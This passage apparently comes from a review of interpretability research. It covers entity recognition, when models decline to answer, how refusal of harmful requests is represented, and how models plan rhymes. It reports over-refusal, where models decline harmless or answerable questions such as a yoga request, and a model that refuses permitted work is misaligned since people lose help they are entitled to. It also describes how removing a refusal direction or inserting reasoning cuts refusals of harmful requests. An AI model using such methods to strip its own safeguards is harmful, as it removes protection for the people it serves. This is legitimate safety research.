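The Haiku study builds on work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who looked in *Do I Know This Entity?* for signs that Google's Gemma 2 models recognize an entity. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

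They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into features, much as the transcoder behind an attribution graph does for the MLP sublayers. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones that did. For example, a feature active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. To find features that track recognition in general, rather than a single topic such as basketball, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity. The best features for known and unknown entities were in the middle layers.

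Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing every component from writing in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. As in Haiku, the interventions were strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream.

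The autoencoders were trained on the version of Gemma that had not been fine-tuned for conversation, yet their features controlled refusals in the fine-tuned version. This suggests that the model learned from ordinary text to recognise entities, and that fine-tuning then connected this ability to refusing.

Recognition also affects whether the model can retrieve an answer. Some later attention heads attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even for entities the model knew, while steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The Haiku graphs could not have shown this effect because they hold attention fixed.

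Recognition does not guarantee a correct answer, as the Karpathy case showed. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes another case, in which the smaller Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic. Steering with recognition features still works on this false belief.

### Measuring the choice in ten models

The second account comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They say a model "commits" when it gives an answer and "abstains" when it declines. "Commits" here does not imply that the choice resists change.

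The study used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and half the questions in each set were answerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definitive answer, for example because they concern the future or an unsolved problem. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not support an answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing a necessary document.

To measure the choice, the researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The margin at the end of the prompt is

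Δ = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among refusal tokens)

Suppose a user asks who will win the 2050 World Cup, and the leading logits are 15.0 for "Brazil", 14.8 for "I", 14.6 for "Unfortunately" and 14.1 for "Cannot". The margin is 15.0 − 14.8 = 0.2, so the model leans toward answering. The program in these experiments always picked the top token, so here it would start with "Brazil". If it instead sampled from these four tokens according to their probabilities, it would start with a refusal 65% of the time.

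The margin's sign matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. The program always picked the top token, so the sign determined whether the first token was on the refusal list. The first token was therefore a good guide to the rest of the reply. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then reversed.

A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models contained information about which questions they could answer. Even so, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. The share ranged from 11% in the larger Qwen to 41% in the smaller Gemma.

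Nguyen and colleagues focus on these unsupported answers, but models also decline questions that are answerable. In the experiments described below, the models initially answered 29.6% of unanswerable questions and declined 32.0% of answerable ones. If the support for declining were too weak, that would explain only the first error.

The margin also counts some sensible replies as errors. In one SQuAD passage, many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question is whose key figures did. The smaller Ministral replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This corrects the false premise, but it counts as an unsupported answer because it does not begin with a refusal. In Haiku, by contrast, the "can't answer" features also activate when the model corrects a premise.

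### Finding the circuit with gates

Nguyen and colleagues used a method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) to look for the components behind the margin. The method multiplies each attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 switches the head off. Training adjusts the gates but not the model's weights.

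Nam and colleagues trained the gates to make the model better at a task such as mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues added gates for the MLP sublayers and trained all the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Select between 72 and 87 candidate components in each model, according to how much their average contributions to the margin differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. Leave all other components on.
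2. Train the candidates' gates for the task alone.
3. Starting from that result, train the gates again with an added pressure to open. A gate that stays below 0.5 belongs to a component that makes the margin worse at separating the two kinds of question. The researchers call this component "abstention-promoting".
4. Return to the result of step 2 and train with a pressure to close. A gate that stays above 0.5 belongs to a component that helps separate the questions, which they call "commitment-promoting".

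If a gate simply follows the pressure each time, its component is irrelevant. Without the pressure, a gate might stay open only because closing it makes no difference.

The two labelled groups make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The share ranged from 2.0% in the larger Gemma to 11.8% in the smaller one. On average, a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers. Starting with four times as many candidates added at most three components in the three models tested, so the circuit's small size does not seem to come from the initial selection. The sum of the circuit's contributions had the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of questions.

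Gating can select different components depending on where training starts. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, 84% of heads helped or harmed performance in at least one of ten runs, but on syntax and common-sense tasks very few did so in every run. A head's role apparently depends on which other heads are active. Nguyen and colleagues kept only components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. This makes their circuit more repeatable, but other circuits might work equally well.

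### Early support for answering, late correction

Nguyen and colleagues report that when the model was given an unanswerable question, contributions to the margin favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether it eventually answered or correctly declined. When it declined, the total of these contributions then dropped sharply. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

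In one example, the 3-billion-parameter Llama received a question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark classes this as an open research problem, but Llama replied that they could. The paper lists 20 contributions from the circuit, which add up as follows:

| Layers | Contribution to the margin | Running total |
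|---|---|---|
| 10–18 | +0.78 | 0.78 |
| 19 | +8.27 | 9.05 |
| 21 | −2.64 | 6.41 |
| 23–25 | +2.65 | 9.06 |
| 26–27 | −4.53 | 4.53 |

The rest of the model added 3.41, bringing the final margin to 7.94. Almost all the early support came from one MLP sublayer in layer 19, and the last two layers removed half of the circuit's total.

The question about Labour doesn't fit this pattern. Its 20 listed contributions add up to −5.22, but the final margin was about +1.4. Contributions outside that list must therefore have added about 6.6 in favour of answering, so the listed components don't explain why the model answered.

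The labelled components followed a similar order. By 70% of the way through the layers, there were on average 2.5 "commitment-promoting" components for each "abstention-promoting" one, with the ratio ranging from 1.2 to 7.3 across the ten models. In the smaller Gemma, the average positions of the two groups differed by only 2% of the network's depth.

How the researchers define the margin could also contribute to the early lead for answering. They trace contributions to the answer token with the highest final score, which is picked from almost the entire vocabulary, while the winning refusal token comes from a list of 17. The top token in a very large group is more likely to have gained support throughout the network, even if early layers play no part in the choice to answer.

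### Removing and amplifying the components

Nguyen and colleagues found that models answered more often after "commitment-promoting" components were removed. If these components pushed a model to answer, removing them should have made it decline more often. Instead, 31.7% of all test questions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. More questions switched to answering than to declining in nine of the ten models, and in Llama 8B the figures were 60.0% and 0.0%. A shortage of answers to withdraw does not explain the imbalance, because the reported error rates imply that the models initially answered about half the questions.

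Removing the "abstention-promoting" components also produced more switches to answering (17.1%) than to declining (7.8%). This fits their label, but most of the imbalance comes from Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, switches to answering averaged 9.2% and switches to declining averaged 9.5%.

The researchers also tripled the components' outputs. For the "commitment-promoting" components, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%. For the "abstention-promoting" ones, it lowered that share to 19.7% and raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. These results support the labels. But if a component simply added support for answering, strengthening it and removing it couldn't both make the model answer more.

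At multiples of 10 or more, the researchers report a striking asymmetry. Amplifying "commitment-promoting" components eliminated nearly all wrongful refusals, while amplifying "abstention-promoting" ones left many unsupported answers in place. They take this to mean that support for declining is inherently weaker. Their explanation starts from the rescaling that each layer applies to the residual stream R. If a component's output h is multiplied by a very large number α,

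(R + αh) / size(R + αh) ≈ h / size(h)

so the rest of the stream is effectively lost, including what the model has computed about the question.

A simpler explanation is that the amplification badly disrupted the models. The first test used questions that the model had wrongly declined, and the second used questions that it had wrongly answered. In both tests, eight of the ten models began almost all of their replies with an answer token, whichever group the researchers had amplified by a factor of 1,000. Any token other than the 17 refusal tokens counts as an answer, even if the reply is nonsense, so a badly disrupted model would appear to answer in both tests. Disruption might also explain some of the switches to answering when the researchers removed components.

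### What the labels measure

The labels themselves offer another explanation for the ablation result. The gates learned from whether each question was answerable, not from whether the model answered it. They respond to the difference between a component's average contributions to the margin on the two kinds of question:

difference = (average on answerable questions) − (average on unanswerable questions)

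A positive difference tends to keep the gate open, and a negative one tends to close it. The first example in the table is from Nguyen and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Component | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | "Abstention-promoting" |
| Q | 0.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | "Commitment-promoting" |
| R | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 | Irrelevant |

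Component P pushes the model to answer every question, and pushes harder on questions the model should decline. It still counts as "abstention-promoting", because the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better when P is switched off. Component Q works as a signal of ignorance should, but it counts as "commitment-promoting". Removing Q raises the margin on unanswerable questions by 2.0, so the model answers more of them. If the real commitment-promoting group contains many components like Q, that would explain why the model so often switched to answering when the group was removed.

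Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect this difference and not the direction of a component's push. They interpret the ablation as showing that the "commitment-promoting" components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The evidence supports this interpretation. Removing those components lowered by an average of 17 percentage points the chance that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one, compared with 7 points for random components and 3 for the "abstention-promoting" group.

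Nam and colleagues call the equivalent groups "facilitating" and "interfering", after their effects on performance. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same kind of gating to overconfident errors and keeps those names, which would be clearer here too. The finding that "commitment-promoting" components come earlier would then mean that helpful components tend to come before harmful ones, which is not evidence about whether support for answering comes before support for declining. The running totals of the margin are better evidence for that order because they don't depend on the labels.

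Gating can miss a component such as R, which adds 3.0 to the margin on every question. R could decide every close case, but the procedure leaves it out because it does not help separate the questions.

The circuit is still useful for predicting when a model should decline. A small classifier trained on the contributions of the circuit's components judged whether questions were answerable with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier using the same number of components from outside the circuit reached about 69%. The contributions therefore contain information that a classifier can extract but that is lost when the model adds them together, though the model may not use it.

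### Comparing the accounts

The difference between the models may be real. Anthropic trained Haiku to avoid guessing in conversation, and the ten open models may have had less training of this kind. Haiku guessed Batkin's sport when the prompt had no conversation format, so even in Haiku, declining is the default only in some contexts.

The question about Batkin also differs from many of the benchmark questions because it tests whether a model recognises a name, whereas they concern familiar subjects but have no available answer. If the Haiku account is right, a familiar subject should weaken the model's default of declining to answer, as Karpathy's name did. A model could then give an unsupported answer in the way both accounts describe, because recognition favours answering early on and support for declining is too weak at the end.

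Differences in method could explain much of the remaining conflict. Nguyen and colleagues measured direct contributions to the first token of the reply, so they could see when components raised the score of "I" or "Sorry", but not when the model first represented that it couldn't answer. A "can't answer" feature might become active in the middle layers and raise the score of "I" only through later components. Declining could then be the default from early in the network but look like a late correction in their measurements.

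Gating could even lead the procedure to mislabel a component that makes the model decline by default. Suppose a component lowers the margin by 2 unless the model recognises the subject. If the model recognises the subject of every answerable question and of no unanswerable one, this component has the same averages as component Q, and the procedure would call it "commitment-promoting". Removing it would make the model answer more, as the ablations did. So those results are compatible with the Haiku account, though they don't confirm it.

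A good test would apply both methods to the same open model, with questions that vary familiarity and answerability separately:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | What did Michael Jordan eat on 3 March 1991? |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Michael Batkin plays tennis. Which sport does he play? | Which sport does Michael Batkin play? |

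Researchers could train the gates on what the model chose instead of on whether the question was answerable. These two labels differ on roughly 30% of the benchmark questions, which should be enough to tell them apart. Researchers could then test whether the resulting components respond to the name, to the missing information or to both.

The most direct way to test whether a model declines or answers by default is to remove the evidence for both. Researchers could replace the activity at the question's tokens with an average over many different questions, leaving the conversation format intact. If declining is the default, the model should decline, because nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features. If support for answering builds up unless something corrects it, the model should begin an answer. They would need to read the full reply, since a disrupted model could start with any word.

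## Refusing or complying with a request

Unlike a model that declines for lack of knowledge, a model that refuses a harmful request often could answer it well, but developers have trained it not to. To refuse, the model must recognize that the request is harmful and, because of that, respond with words such as "I apologize". Early work often treated these two processes as the same thing inside the network, but later experiments have distinguished between them.

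### From bleach and ammonia to "I apologize"

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing them creates chloramine, a toxic gas. The request doesn't mention the gas, so the model has to infer the danger. Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for the first word of the refusal, "I".

In the graph, features for the particular harm fed general harmful-request features. These fed refusal features, which promoted "I". Suppressing key features in this chain could stop the refusal, so the chain affected the reply.

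The researchers then used estimates of how strongly features influence one another in general, not just on this prompt. Working backwards from a harmful-request feature, they found features for many specific kinds of harm. They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

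Features for specific harms, such as hidden backdoors in software, were mostly active in ordinary text, while the general harmful-request features were mostly active in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general category of requests to refuse. Fine-tuning seems to have connected Gemma's recognition of names to declining in much the same way.

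Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, the bleach-and-ammonia graph can't show how the model brought information about the two chemicals together.

### The single-direction claim

Two years ago, the leading account of refusal was much simpler. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activity over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

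r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's request. They then kept the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Adding r to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing r greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests.

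These experiments show that the direction has a strong effect on refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. The experiments also covered only one reason for refusing, which is that the request is harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Each category gave a different direction. The typical cosine between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.)

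Steering along these different directions nevertheless had similar effects. The researchers built a test set on which each unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the pattern was broadly similar with weaker steering. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left the rates nearly unchanged at 50% and 47%.

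The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. The one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for professional advice produced disclaimers. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features shared across the categories and a larger set specific to one or a few. Removing one category's direction often left other kinds of refusal in place. A single direction can therefore push a model towards refusing without being the whole mechanism.

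### Separating harm from refusal

To find out what such directions represent, researchers need cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, testing two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They measured activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. At each position, they asked whether these unusual cases looked more like ordinary refused harmful requests or ordinary accepted harmless ones. On average, the answer depended on the position:

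| Request | End of the request: closer to | Just before the reply: closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

At the first position, the activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly whether the model refused or complied. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern at the second position appeared only in later layers.

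Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harm direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

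This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. But any large enough disturbance can change a reply, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards harm at first flipped 23% of replies. When the steering strength was matched to a random-direction control, the harm direction flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe". Harm may still have its own direction in Llama, but this experiment no longer supports the claim that the direction controls the model's judgment. The paper now rests its causal claim on Qwen2.5-14B, where 33% of replies flipped.

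### Harm in the middle layers, refusal at the end

Harm and refusal also separate by layer. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model, in English and five Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and its layers are numbered 0 to 18.

At layer 11, the harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages, with cosine similarities of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Refusal rates still varied between languages, so detecting harm did not guarantee a refusal.

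The researchers compared replies that refused with replies that complied. The two groups' averages along the harm direction differed most at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen refusal would have a higher harm reading than a randomly chosen compliant reply only about 75% of the time.

The full difference in activity between refusing and complying was much larger in later layers, with a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. At every layer it was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10. The lengths probably exaggerate how late the refusal forms, because activity in layer 18 is unusually large in general, but this does not affect the angle.

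The harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular but causally connected. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass. This raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.70 at that layer, but the gain had disappeared by the output. When they added it again for every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests.

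They conclude that the refusal takes shape as the model generates text and cannot be read from a single pass. The second experiment supports this better than the first. In the single pass, the log-probability of refusal tokens at the output was about −38 even without steering, so a gain of 1.70 would not have produced a refusal even if it had lasted.

Repeated steering worked best in the earlier layers. In a separate comparison, it restored 93% of refusals at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the decision becomes fixed around layers 11 and 12. The drop is consistent with that, but it could also occur because later steering has fewer layers left to affect.

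In the last layer, the experts raise the refusal score and attention lowers it. The researchers estimated each part's effect by multiplying its output by the refusal score's sensitivity to that output. The experts raised the score by 9.5, and attention lowered it by 8.9. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had accepted, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two of the later layers opposed each other in a similar way. These results show that attention makes refusal less likely, but they don't show that refusing and complying compete, because nobody tested whether attention lowers the refusal score more when support for complying is stronger.

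### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson asked what information refusal depends on in four models, and when it becomes fixed. The main experiment used matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as help with embezzling an employer's money and help with managing it honestly. Some patches copied the full activation from one request to the other, and others copied only the part along a few directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text.

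In OLMo-3-7B, 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on an internal measure of moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. One harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. So refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of what the model represents about right and wrong. The contrast is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero.

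In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. Harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal, so the model's refusals appear to draw on moral content beyond harm.

| Model | What refusal uses | When it becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm | Still reversible at the layer tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm, but unclear how much more | Still reversible at the layer tested |
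| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Partly fixed by layer 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, judging by correlation alone | Reversible during written reasoning |

The Llama result comes closest to a test of commitment. Before layer 15, replacing harmful content with harmless content consistently lowered an internal refusal score. At layer 16, the same replacement had no clear effect. It still lowered the score at the equivalent point in OLMo-3, so late patches do not always fail. Llama's commitment applied only to refusing, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised the score. The experiment measured this score, not the model's replies.

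Inserting reasoning that a harmless request was harmful made GPT-OSS refuse in 7 of 7 cases. Inserting the opposite argument reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 when repeated. An internal refusal score also shifted, but scores along about one in five random directions shifted at least as much, so the refusal score adds little to the evidence from the replies.

Removing the refusal direction at a single layer of OLMo-3 unexpectedly increased refusals overall, although some replies changed from refusal to compliance. The four models differ in size, training and design, so the table can't show which of these causes the differences in their results.

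### Refusal in written reasoning

A chat model that answers immediately has to start refusing or complying with its first word. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether this reasoning affects the outcome. They gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five replies based on each one. An automatic grader scored the replies from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

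If one piece of reasoning always leads to a score of 0 and another, equally common, always leads to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all replies but 0 once the reasoning is held fixed. In all four models, holding the reasoning fixed made the outcome more consistent. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

The researchers then selected prompts on which the outcome varied widely from one piece of reasoning to another, but hardly at all when the model answered repeatedly from the same reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cutoff. On 32 such prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B often settled on an outcome after the first sentence. GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually.

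Small differences in the wording of an opening sentence could greatly change the average score. On one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to averages of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. In a Qwen model trained on the same teacher's outputs, the same openings led to averages of 1.00 and 0.13. Another opening was not decisive, averaging 0.18 in the first model and 0.58 in the second.

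The researchers supplied the opening sentences themselves, so the sentences caused the difference in the model's response rather than revealing a choice it had already made. But reasoning made an unusually large difference on these 32 prompts, so the result doesn't describe refusals in general. The outcome had stopped changing when the model continued undisturbed, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether a later contrary sentence could still reverse it. A later section covers this question for written reasoning in general.

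### What "decided to refuse" can mean

A model may refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room without having judged the question harmful. In such a case, its activity at the end of the question represents the request as harmless, while its activity just before the reply already matches a refusal. The first measurement shows whether the model has recognised harm, and a researcher who treated it as the model's decision would wrongly predict that the model would comply.

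The refusal signal just before the reply is a better candidate for the decision, because it matches what the model does even when the request's harmfulness would predict the opposite. The late layers then turn it into particular words. In Sarvam-30B, activity changes most in these layers, but steering along the refusal direction from that stage rarely produced a refusal. A large change in the late layers can therefore mostly reflect how the model words a choice that depended on earlier activity.

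A claim that a model "has decided to refuse" by a certain layer or sentence should specify which changes would no longer affect the reply. For Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16, the evidence supports only the claim that removing the harmful content no longer lowers the refusal score. For GPT-OSS-20B, even a refusal that looks certain from the prompt can depend on reasoning the model has not yet written.

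## Planning ahead: rhyme words and puzzle routes

A model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write towards it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. A representation of the later word must cause the model to output that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). Predicting the later word with a probe is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable even though it doesn't need a plan.

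A plan can also be more or less settled. A model may represent several candidates at once, weight one more heavily than the others, or be unable to switch from that one. Only the last is commitment, and showing it requires an intervention that changes the plan when applied early but not when applied later.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. These features later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise rather than plan the rhyme.

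The planned word also shaped the words before it. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model instead wrote lines that led to "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

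Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

To locate the plan, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planning features are active only there, and the model can use them at later tokens through attention. The intervention's failure at later tokens therefore doesn't show that the plan was already fixed. Editing the line break still changed the last word when the rest of the second line was already in place, so the plan remained open to revision until the end of the line.

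Haiku held two candidates and preferred one. As with the pre-eclampsia diagnosis, the experiments don't show that the leading candidate suppressed its rival.

### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for similar plans in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that doesn't need a transcoder. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, they averaged its activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token.

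Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. It produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the wording changed well before the rhyme.

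In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads, 30.3 and 31.15, carry much of this information to the second line. Maar and colleagues tested this on four couplets by replacing the two heads' outputs with those they produce under steering, while leaving the rest of the model unsteered. In one couplet, the margin for the steered wording over the original was −2.6 normally, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads patched. Patching the heads therefore raised the margin by 7.21, or 89% of the 8.08 increase from steering. Across the four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%.

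The plan's location varies between models. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan is located, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in Gemma 3 27B, blocking attention to the line break did not stop the model from rhyming, because it could still attend to the last word of the first line. Blocking attention to both positions stopped it from rhyming.

These models also seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they could change a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

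### How far ahead do they plan?

Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead to the rhyme, those words should make the rhyme more likely. This happened in all 23 models, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

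Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets using transcoder features in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their conclusion was mostly negative, but they did find evidence of forward planning. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

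The researchers then removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering. When they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it completed both versions with that rhyme about equally often. The words written under steering therefore did little to prepare for the new rhyme. The result also counts against the idea that the words already written commit the model to a rhyme, since a line written for the old rhyme did not make it harder to switch.

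The Qwen models' circuits suggest that they write most of the line without a plan. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most models produced the rhyme more than two words too soon.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words set up the rhyme, as "in the" sets up "night". Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of this short-range planning. When they steered larger models towards a word in ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent and contained both the word and preceding words adapted to it.

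Planning is clearer over one or two words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Removing the accountant features made "an" less likely. On prompts the model got wrong, strengthening features of this kind made "an" more likely. These changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the model uses "a", the more common article, by default. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", although the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same features.

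Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering changes a planned answer or only the grammar leading up to it. They told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, then had it complete "Now there". The model normally answered "are 3". When they steered it towards "1", it produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead put "is" in the prompt without steering, it never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the planned number as well as the verb, though it worked much less well on other prompts.

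A probe can predict a later word from activity that has little effect on that word. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes can predict attributes of a response before the model writes it, and that they do this better in larger models of the same family. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on stories that introduce an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four animals would appear. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. Earlier tokens may also carry the choice, so the result shows only that the activity at the last token had little influence by itself.

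### A claim of irrevocable commitment

Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026, substantially corrected in July) makes the strongest claim about commitment. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early decision that attention heads sustain and no later layer corrects.

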